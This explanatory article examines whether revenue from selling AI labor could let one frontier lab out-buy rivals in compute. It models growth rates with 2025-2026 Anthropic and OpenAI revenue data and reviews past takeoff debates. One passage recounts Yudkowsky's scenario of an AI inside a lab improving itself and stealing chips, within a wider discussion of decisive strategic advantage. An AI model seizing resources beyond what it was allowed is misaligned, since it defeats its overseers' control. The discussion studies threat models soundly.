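# Revenue from AI Labor and the Race for Computing Power

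## How could selling AI workers put one company ahead in computing power?

AI labor is work done by AI systems and sold in place of, or alongside, human work. The main sellers are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general AI models. Some customers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Others, mostly businesses, pay for each token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long, that a model reads or writes for them. As models have become able to work through longer tasks unaided, buying AI labor has become more like hiring. Todd's 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the price of a one-hour programming task at about 30 cents with Anthropic's agents, compared with $30 for a person.

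AI labs use sales revenue to pay for part of the enormous computing power they need. A lab that sells more AI work can therefore buy more computing power, build a better model and sell even more work. Some researchers think that during a rapid rise in AI capability, this cycle could put one lab so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up. Others expect competitors, suppliers, slow adoption by customers or a shortage of chips to stop it.

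### Compute, revenue and takeoff

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centers, that labs use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters over a very large body of data. Inference is running the trained model to serve users. Training and inference compete for chips inside every lab, because a chip being used to serve customers is unavailable to researchers. A lab must therefore use some of its compute to serve customers so that it can earn the money for more.

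Compute also limits how many AI workers a company can sell. Todd estimated that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that rents for around $2 an hour, can run about ten workers with the abilities of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. Each worker would therefore need about 20 cents of chip rental an hour. By the same estimate, all the compute in the world could run only about 100 million such workers. Mowshowitz wrote in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI becomes able to do most or all labor, the amount of inference someone can run will matter to economic power in roughly the way labor does today.

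Labs and journalists report sales in two ways that are easy to confuse. Recognized revenue is what a company has booked in a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a yearly figure. If a lab's monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, it books $18 billion for the year but can announce a run rate of $24 billion in December. Accounting also differs between labs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, points out that when customers buy tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is.

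Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and researchers measure it from different starting points. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who starts from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value. He expects AI to take about three years to go from 20 to 100 percent, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. The length matters here because a company needs time to earn revenue from AI workers and turn it into more computing power.

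### The loop, one link at a time

A better model brings in more paid work when it can finish tasks that earlier models could not. You and Bye suggest that something like this happened around the end of 2025, when coding agents became good enough for a much wider set of buyers. They leave open whether the burst of sales that followed will fade, as the one after ChatGPT's launch did, or whether agents will pass further thresholds, such as being able to handle large projects or office work outside programming.

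The lab then has to turn sales into earnings. It pays for inference, staff, and often a cloud company's services as a reseller. What remains is its margin, though a margin figure means little unless we know which of these costs have been deducted. Investors can shorten this step. When they see sales rising, they invest in expectation of future sales, so the lab can order chips long before it has earned enough to pay for them. You and Bye count this investment as part of the loop, which seems right, but it means that a lab's compute depends on what investors believe about its revenue as well as on the revenue itself.

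Next the lab must find chips to buy or rent, which it may be unable to do even with plenty of money. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its early 2026 growth, partly because there was not enough compute to meet demand.

With more compute, a lab can train larger models, run more experiments and put more AI agents to work on research. Todd roughly estimated that if AI tools make a lab's researchers 1.6 times as productive, AI progress overall becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, because it also depends on other inputs, especially compute. On that estimate, a lab short of chips cannot make up the difference with better AI assistants alone.

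Earning money from AI workers and turning it into computing power takes time, and takeoff might be short. If takeoff lasts a year or two and a new data center takes as long to build, money earned during takeoff would mostly go toward chips that someone else already owns, and the leader would have to outbid their current users. Money earned in the years before takeoff is more useful because it can pay for data centers that open in time.

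### What would make it favor one lab

Every lab with paying customers runs some version of this loop. It puts one lab ahead only if that lab's product earns more than its rivals' products, the lab keeps the earnings, and it turns them into compute that its rivals cannot match.

A company with the best AI workers may not earn more than its rivals. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts mostly from 2008, the economist Robin Hanson listed what determines how far the best firm in a contest gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger when buyers are very sensitive to quality and when past wins help a firm win again, and smaller when information about the winning design leaks out. For AI labor, the gap depends partly on how much more customers will pay for the best worker when the second best is nearly as good and perhaps much cheaper.

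Hanson's list also includes the point that firms that need inputs from one another share in one another's success, so part of the winner's gain goes to its suppliers. A frontier lab buys chips from a chip designer and often rents its data centers from a cloud company, and either supplier can raise its prices when the lab does well.

The leader's share of computing power depends on how much it spends relative to everyone else who wants the same chips. Suppose two labs take in $40 billion and $20 billion a year, and both triple their revenue. The gap between them widens from $20 billion to $60 billion, but if both spend the same fraction of their revenue on the same chips at the same prices, the leader still buys twice as many as its rival, and its share stays the same. That share changes only with differential growth, which is the leader's growth rate minus its rivals'.

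Reports of record sales often mix growth in the whole market with share taken from competitors. According to You and Bye, part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI, so they look at the two companies' combined revenue to remove that effect. Todd drew the same distinction and asked whether Anthropic's growth would slow to the industry's pace once it had no more market share to take. OpenAI had many times Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2025, but Anthropic had reportedly passed it by the summer of 2026. This counts against a simple version of the loop, in which higher revenue keeps a company ahead. A defender of the loop can answer that neither company was then selling anything close to a full substitute for a skilled worker.

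A lead in revenue, even a lasting one, is also much less than a "decisive strategic advantage", the takeoff debate's term for a lead so great that its holder could take over the world. A lab might earn twice as much as its nearest competitor for a decade and remain subject to taxes, courts and armies. In 2008, Hanson imagined a leading firm trillions of dollars richer than anyone before it, and still found it hard to see how it could get far enough ahead of its closest competitors to take over.

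### One leader or many

The idea that selling machine workers might finance their maker's lead predates today's AI labs. Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and sells almost nothing until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson thought this implausible because improving most tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Hanson took more seriously a scenario in which several projects race to make software copies of human brains. Some project starts selling these workers once they cost well below human wages, because the revenue is too large to pass up even at the risk of leaks. Hanson allowed that the revenue might help this project pull ahead. But buyers would need months or years to win regulatory approval and reorganize their work around the new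 workers, and Hanson doubted the front-runner would be much more than a year ahead.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed to the debate, replied that the leader need not wait for the market. It could copy a few trusted experts into millions of workers with the same aims, buy much of the existing hardware, and have the workers make themselves cheaper to run. This is the closest example in Hanson and Yudkowsky of a company buying a decisive amount of computing power, and it depends on the copies staying united. Hanson doubted they would, and expected them to quarrel as twins and ideologues do.

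Daniel Kokotajlo revived the argument in an August 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reasoned that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive in the industrial era, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in a takeoff. A lab could gain such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using the ones others publish. In this version of the argument, the leader sells almost nothing and relies on investors' money.

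Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a lab that refuses to sell its AI would lose to labs that sell theirs. Companies let others use their technology for money, which they spend on developing more of it and on physical capital. Once AI is very valuable, a lab that doesn't trade would have less money each year than its ordinary competitors, and a backer rich enough to support it at the start of takeoff would be poor by comparison three years later. Christiano expected powerful AI to arrive in an economy already full of slightly weaker AI from many sellers, each depending on the others' products. To own more compute than all others combined, a project would already have to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and at that scale it would be a coalition of states.

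In this exchange, the revenue loop was originally an argument for many competitors. It supports a single leader only if the lab with the best technology also sells the most. Kokotajlo doubted that sales alone could take a company that far, since governments would tax or nationalize it and rivals would copy it. Another participant noted that a lab can sell the use of its AI without handing over the software, much as Google sells the benefits of its search algorithms. This removes part of the conflict between hoarding the technology and selling it, and frontier labs mostly do business this way today.

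Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) attributes the error to confusing a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind blowing equally on both cars provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for public progress that every lab can use.

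When compute grows faster, the same ratio between two companies amounts to a shorter lead in time. Suppose the leader has one and a half times its rival's compute and both stocks triple every year. The rival reaches the leader's present level in a little over four months. If both stocks instead grow tenfold a year, the delay falls to about two months. Months may not be the right measure, though. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in months, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. For AI labor, there is a good case for using the ratio, because a lab with one and a half times the chips can run one and a half times the workers however quickly its rival is growing.

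In the review, Kokotajlo partly accepted the opposing view but still thought that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so their remaining disagreement was largely about companies.

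*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) uses the economics of firms to argue against a dominant AI company. It discusses a report by the technologist Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as many narrow services, often from separate suppliers. Hanson compared the fear of one all-purpose AI to Marx's expectation that each industry would end in a monopoly. Firms grow when work needs tight coordination or is hard to write into a contract, and otherwise smaller ones tend to be more efficient. Drexler's critics answered that a single general system would outperform a collection of parts at most tasks, and so would sell better. The general-purpose models that labs sell in 2026 look more like what the critics described, although several companies make them.

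Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in 2008, thought sales might hardly matter. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he responded to Christiano's essay on takeoff, which predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, because AI slightly weaker than the transformative kind would already be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology often has almost none of the effect, and asked where to find the earlier company with most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. He expected regulation and reluctance to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy. Meanwhile, an AI inside one lab might learn to improve itself and, in one scenario he sketched, steal the chips it needed, in which case the lab would not need customers.

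The labs' sales since then are evidence against the strongest version of this view, that AI will earn very little before it becomes dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined run rate of about $105 billion by August 2026. But You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market is about a thousandth of the world economy, far from the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted.

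## How much faster than its rivals must the leader's revenue grow?

A model of two companies, using mostly arithmetic, is enough to work out how quickly a leader's share of computing power rises when its revenue grows faster than its rivals'.

### The model

Let K be the compute a lab has, counted in H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). Over a year, K changes by

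ΔK = (mR + F)/p − dK

R is the lab's revenue for the year, and m is the share of it that the lab spends on new compute. F is money for compute from any other source, such as investors, lenders or a parent company's older businesses. The price of one unit of compute is p, and d is the fraction of the lab's compute that wears out or becomes obsolete during the year. Suppose a lab starts the year with two million units and takes in $40 billion in revenue. It spends half of that on compute, plus $10 billion from investors. At $30,000 a unit, it buys a million units. If a fifth of its original units wear out or become obsolete, it ends the year with 2.6 million.

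Now take two labs that start with equal revenue, spend the same share of it on compute, pay the same price and have no outside money. The ratio between their purchases is then simply the ratio between their revenues. Let a be the leader's yearly growth factor, meaning the number by which its revenue multiplies in a year, and let b be the rival's. After t years the leader is buying (a/b)^t times as much compute a year as the rival. Setting this equal to 9 and taking logarithms gives

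t = ln 9 / ln(a/b)

At a ratio of 9 to 1, the leader makes 90 percent of the two labs' purchases. This threshold is arbitrary, but the answer is not very sensitive to it. Reaching 3 to 1 takes exactly half as long, and reaching 99 to 1 takes only about twice as long.

The formula can also be run backwards, to find how fast the leader must grow if it has only so many years.

| Years to reach 9 to 1 | Required a/b | Leader's yearly growth if the rival triples |
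|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 27x |
| 2 | 3.0 | 9x |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.2x |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.7x |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.7x |

If a leader and its rival start with equal revenue and the rival's revenue triples every year, the leader's must grow more than sixfold a year to be nine times as large after three years. Davidson estimated that AI would take about that long to become able to do every human job. If the takeoff lasted only one year, the leader's revenue would have to grow 27-fold.

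### Why installed compute lags behind purchases

A lab's chips include those it bought in earlier years, when the leader and its rival were buying more similar amounts. Suppose each lab buys one unit in the first year, after which the leader's purchases grow tenfold a year and the rival's 3.4-fold. In the third year the leader buys 100 units and the rival 11.6, a ratio of 8.7. Over all three years, though, the leader has bought 111 units and the rival 16, a ratio of about 7. If the two also started with equal stocks of chips, the ratio would be lower still.

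Retiring old chips raises the installed ratio, because it removes purchases made when the labs were level. If a fifth of the stock retires each year, the ratio in this example rises to 7.3. If d is 1, there is no lag. This describes a lab that rents all its compute one year at a time and so has only what it is currently paying for. Frontier labs are somewhere in between, since they rent much of their compute but often under contracts lasting many years.

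### Three growth rates for the leader

Early in 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI from the point at which each first reached $1 billion a year. It found that Anthropic's revenue grew 10x a year and OpenAI's grew 3.4x. At those rates, two buyers that start out equal would reach a ratio of 9 to 1 in 2.0 years. The statistical ranges around the two trends (8x to 12x for Anthropic, 3.3x to 3.6x for OpenAI) put the time between 1.7 and 2.8 years. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year after July 2025, and at that rate it would take 3.0 years.

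The two companies themselves expected slower growth. According to Epoch AI, investor reports showed OpenAI budgeting for growth of about 2.2x in 2026 and Anthropic projecting 4x or less. At annual growth of 2.2x and 4x, the 9 to 1 ratio would be 3.7 years away.

On the fitted trends, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion a year. Growing tenfold each year, Anthropic would earn about $4.3 trillion a year two years later, while OpenAI would earn about $500 billion. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the entire generative AI market in August 2026. AI that could replace skilled workers in most jobs might conceivably earn trillions, but it would have to spread through the economy very quickly to do so by 2028.

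Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 give a slower rate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. At that pace, revenue would multiply by 4.6 in a year. If the rival triples its revenue each year, as OpenAI roughly did in the year to August 2026, the leader needs 5.1 years to reach a revenue ratio of 9 to 1.

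A company could hardly grow that much through sales alone. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. If it grew 4.6-fold a year for 5.1 years, it would exceed $170 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. A leader that grows only moderately faster than its rival would reach the limit of the market long before the rival became negligible.

The comparison of 4.6x with 3x also sets Anthropic's annualized growth over one quarter against OpenAI's growth over a full year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's growth over the second quarter at nearly 50 percent, or almost 5x annualized. On quarterly figures, the two companies were growing at practically the same rate, so the leader was not pulling ahead. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, while OpenAI's had nearly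 tripled. If those yearly rates continued, Anthropic's lead would reach 9 to 1 in about a year and a half. Depending on the period over which one measures growth, the same quarter's results can therefore imply that the leader reaches 9 to 1 in a year and a half, in five years or never.

The most recent figures for Anthropic are run rates. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) dates the $65 billion to the end of July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the figure at $81 billion three months later. That is a rise of 25 percent in three months, equivalent to 2.4x a year. If a rival's revenue triples each year, the purchases of a leader growing at 2.4x shrink by about a fifth each year relative to the rival's.

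But OpenAI was no longer growing threefold. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If OpenAI stayed flat while Anthropic kept growing at 2.4x a year, two equal buyers would reach a ratio of 9 to 1 in 2.5 years. However, two months is a very short time from which to project a standstill. You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion in late August, so it grew by up to 25 percent in the roughly three months to the end of November, equivalent to up to 2.4x a year, the same rate as Anthropic's. Probably neither company was clearly outgrowing the other in the autumn of 2026.

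Annualizing a single quarter also magnifies small errors. If Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was 5 percent higher than $65 billion, its annualized growth falls from 2.4x to 2.0x. The July figure came from an unnamed source who said only that the run rate had "topped" that amount. The October figure came from the company, which scales up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Growth itself can also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, which annualizes to over 33x, and a quarter later the same calculation gave 4.6x.

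### When the two companies are not equal

Few rivals start level. Let s be the leader's purchases at the start divided by the rival's. The time to reach 9 to 1 becomes

t = ln(9/s) / ln(a/b)

If the leader starts behind, s is below 1. At the beginning of 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion and OpenAI's about $21 billion, so s was 0.43 if both spent the same share of revenue on compute. At Epoch AI's trend rates, this lengthens the wait from 2.0 to 2.8 years. By the third quarter Anthropic was ahead, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. With that head start, the wait at growth rates of 4.6x and 3x would be 3.9 years, compared with 5.1 from an equal start. Part of the head start exists because the two companies book cloud sales differently. This affects s more than the growth rates, which compare each company's revenue with its own earlier revenue.

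A difference in m works the same way. If the rival spends twice as large a share of its revenue on compute as the leader does, s is one half. The leader then needs eight more months if its revenue grows 10x a year and the rival's grows 3.4x, or 1.6 more years if the rates are 4.6x and 3x. This defence is limited because the rival cannot keep doubling the share of revenue it spends on chips.

Labs do not publish m in this form. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute, due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is 87 percent of its October run rate. This percentage overstates m because much of the money pays for compute Anthropic already uses, its revenue may be much higher by the time the payments are due, and investors can cover some of them.

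The price of compute, p, can also differ between labs. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost it significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab that grows faster than it planned is likely to need more of this expensive compute. If the leader paid 50 percent more per unit than its rival on average, it would need almost another year of growing revenue 4.6x a year, against the rival's 3x, to make up for the higher price.

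Outside money currently matters more than any of these. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26.0 billion from a group of chip and cloud companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The total is three and a half times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source who spoke to Forlini. But it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

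Sums this large from investors can reduce the effect of a revenue lead on how much compute each company buys. Suppose the leader takes in $68 billion a year and the rival $40 billion, and each spends half on compute. The leader then buys 1.7 times as much compute as the rival. If each also spends $100 billion from investors on compute that year, the leader buys only 1.12 times as much.

How long outside money can protect a rival depends on how fast that money grows. Suppose the leader and a rival each spend $20 billion of revenue a year on compute, and the rival spends another $60 billion a year from a search or advertising business. If that $60 billion stays constant, it delays the 9 to 1 ratio by only about two months at Epoch AI's trend rates, because the leader's revenue, growing tenfold a year, soon dwarfs it. If the outside money grows as fast as the rival's AI revenue, the wait rises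 from 2.0 to 3.3 years, or from 5.1 to 8.4 years if the leader's revenue grows 4.6x a year and the rival's grows 3x. If it grows as fast as the leader's revenue, the leader never catches up with the rival's spending.

Money from investors is less independent of AI revenue than money from a search business, because investors respond to revenue growth. Forlini suggests that slowing revenue growth may be one reason OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both its target valuation and the amount it sought. Anthropic's shares, meanwhile, were trading 45 percent above their offering price. If investors follow revenue in this way, F widens the gap that sales have opened, at least until investors change their minds.

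### What the model leaves out

The model has only two buyers. If a lab outspent one rival by 9 to 1, but all other buyers together bought eight times as much as that rival, the lab would get half of all purchases, not 90 percent. The model also assumes that chips arrive in the year the lab pays for them and that p does not rise when the leader tries to buy more, although a large enough buyer would push up its own costs when supply is short. K covers all of a lab's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.

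The model's most important omission is the effect of compute on revenue. Revenue determines how much compute a lab can buy, but compute has no effect on revenue, which grows at whatever rate one assumes. If a lab's revenue were instead proportional to its compute, and both labs paid for compute only with revenue, the lab with twice the compute would earn twice as much and buy twice as many chips. Both would grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them would never change. The lead widens by itself only if doubling a lab's compute more than doubles its revenue. If revenue less than doubles, the smaller lab grows faster and gradually catches up. Whether revenue more than doubles depends largely on how much more customers will pay for the best AI worker than for the second best.

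## How fast has frontier AI revenue grown?

OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and reached an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion during 2023. Anthropic's run rate was about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The researchers You and Bye track the two companies' combined run rate.

Their series rises from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. The last row of the table extends it to the end of October by adding Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion to OpenAI's, which was roughly $50 billion both a month earlier and a month later.

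| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth since the previous row | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | | 4% |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x | 30% |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x | 62% |
| End of October 2026 | $131 billion | under 3x | 62% |

Revenue growth sped up until August and then slowed sharply. Anthropic's share rose from 4 to 62 percent in a little over two and a half years, but it did not rise between August and the end of October. These shares are rough because the two companies count their sales differently.

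### Recognized revenue and run rates

Anthropic disclosed its recognized revenue in the autumn of 2026, as it prepared to go public. It booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Anthropic left the third quarter out of the first version of its prospectus and added it in an amendment a week later, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was 3.7 times the $4.6 billion that the research firm Sacra gives for all of 2025 in its company profile, *Anthropic*.

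Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. If customers spent $5 billion on usage in 28 days and $1.3 billion on a month of subscriptions, the run rate would be $80.6 billion. A single busy month can therefore raise the figure substantially. In May 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) cited an anonymous account in Axios of a company that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had not limited its employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If the story is true, that spending would have added about $6 billion to a run rate of $47 billion.

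Anthropic cautions that nobody outside the company has verified its run rate and that holidays can affect it (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). In the third quarter, at least, the run rate was close to recognized revenue, which was $68 billion when annualized. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, about $71 billion at the end of September.

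Anthropic will lose some of its revenue because it is cutting off customers it found were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, according to *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), a report by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Anthropic estimated that these customers accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If their share was the same in October, losing them would take $4 billion to $6 billion off the $81 billion run rate. Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate in October alone, so at that pace it would make up the loss in two or three weeks.

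### Are the two companies' figures comparable?

OpenAI is still a private company, so its revenue figures mostly come from leaks. Its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation*. For the third quarter, it reported $10 billion to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

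These numbers understate OpenAI relative to Anthropic because the two companies book cloud sales differently. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. FutureSearch estimated that switching to OpenAI's method, net booking, would have cut Anthropic's headline figures by 20 to 40 percent. The upper estimate looks too high, because it implies that the cloud companies keep more than four-fifths of what marketplace customers pay. But even a 40 percent cut would leave Anthropic with $10.2 billion for the third quarter, about the same as OpenAI.

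The run rates at the end of September are harder to compare. The Financial Times put OpenAI's near $50 billion, which FutureSearch describes as a net figure. In the same week, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with its finances. Perhaps Mills's sources counted cloud sales at full price, as Anthropic does. In that case, the two companies had almost the same run rate, about $70 billion. OpenAI's $10 billion of booked sales in the quarter fits the lower figure much better, but OpenAI books its sales net, so this doesn't rule out a run rate of $70 billion with cloud sales counted at full price.

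In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions. At OpenAI, consumer subscriptions alone made up about 60 percent of revenue, according to FutureSearch, although business sales have since overtaken consumer sales. Subscribers pay the same fee in a month when they use a model less, while customers who pay by the token pay less immediately. Anthropic's revenue should therefore rise and fall faster than OpenAI's as demand changes.

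OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding the money from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). This resembles Anthropic's method, but OpenAI has not said how many days of usage it projects from.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's around the end of March 2026. OpenAI's was about $21 billion at the start of the year and stayed near $25 billion from February through the spring. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of December to $14 billion on February 12, $30 billion on April 1 and $47 billion on May 7, according to the dates Willison collected. Even after a 40 percent reduction to allow for cloud sales, Anthropic's run rate had passed OpenAI's by early May. OpenAI had more recognized revenue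 in the first quarter, and Anthropic had more in the second. Fortune (2026) recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called this perhaps the most likely outcome in a December 2025 interview.

Much of Anthropic's growth probably came from coding agents, which write, run and test software with little supervision. Anthropic gives no separate figure for them, but outside estimates put the run rate of Claude Code, its coding agent, at $500 million in September 2025, $8 billion in May 2026 and nearly $15 billion in August. Anthropic's total run rate rose by $38 billion between the end of December and May, so Claude Code can directly account for at most about a fifth of that increase. But Anthropic also sells its models to companies that build their own coding tools, such as Cursor. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 54 percent of all spending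 on language models for coding, and OpenAI 21 percent.

Coding agents can bring in a lot of revenue from few users. To complete one task, an agent may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests, and the customer pays for each call. FutureSearch estimates that agents use 10 to 100 times as much compute per developer per day as chat. This helps explain how Anthropic could overtake OpenAI, whose chatbot had around 900 million weekly users. About 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, according to InterCapital, while OpenAI had relied more on consumers, whose numbers were no longer growing quickly.

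OpenAI recovered in the summer, partly by selling more of the same kind of product. Its run rate grew more than 20 percent in July, helped by coding, subscriptions and advertising. Sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September, according to Mills. Sacra observes that many companies use both labs' models and move work between them as new releases change which is best at a given task. Because customers switch so easily, a lab can gain or lose the lead within a few months.

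### Google, xAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn only a little over half of all generative AI revenue. The newsletter Exponential View, which You and Bye cite, estimates the whole market at nearly $200 billion a year. Its estimate counts each dollar once, even when a company that sells an AI product pays part of its revenue to the lab whose model it uses. The remaining $90 billion or so goes to a variety of other companies, few of which develop frontier models.

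Every other company whose main business was developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. These companies included the Chinese labs, France's Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which had a run rate of nearly $4 billion, so SpaceX's AI sales are now larger than xAI's were.

China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI counts income from several sources, including the extra cloud and advertising business that AI brings in. The Chinese firms' revenue may understate how much people use their models. Some of the most popular are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and another company can collect the fees.

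Google's AI revenue is the hardest to estimate because the company builds its Gemini models into Search, its office software and its cloud services. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of that growth came from renting computing power to AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Google owns a large stake. Ehsan points out that part of the money Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending. We therefore cannot work out how much customers pay for Gemini from Google Cloud's growth.

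### Comparison with earlier technology companies

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Exponential View reports that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off a year or two after they find a product that sells. The largest technology companies have recently grown by 20 to 30 percent a year. Amazon's cloud business is still much larger than Anthropic, with $46 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it grew 39 percent in a year while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold.

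In April 2026 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote that he could find no company in any industry or era that had grown as fast as Anthropic at a similar size without acquisitions. Anthropic's revenue run rate was then $30 billion. VandeHei's search was informal. Anthropic's accounting does not explain the fast growth, because the company has booked cloud sales the same way since at least 2023.

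You and Bye calculate that if the two labs' revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. By then, either the labs' growth must have slowed or AI must have transformed the economy.

### Is growth slowing?

Anthropic's recognized revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. Its growth had slowed in a similar way less than a year before. Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 and for the first nine months of that year, and *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives it for the second quarter. Subtracting these figures gives the revenue for the missing quarters.

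| Quarter | Anthropic's recognized revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue growth fell for two quarters in a row during 2025, to 48 percent, then nearly tripled as coding agents took off. A projection made at the end of 2025 that extended the slowdown would have been far too low. The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is different because growth fell in dollars as well as in percentages. Anthropic added $5.4 billion that quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second, whereas at the end of 2025 it was still adding slightly more revenue each quarter than it had the quarter before.

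Lower prices explain little of this. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

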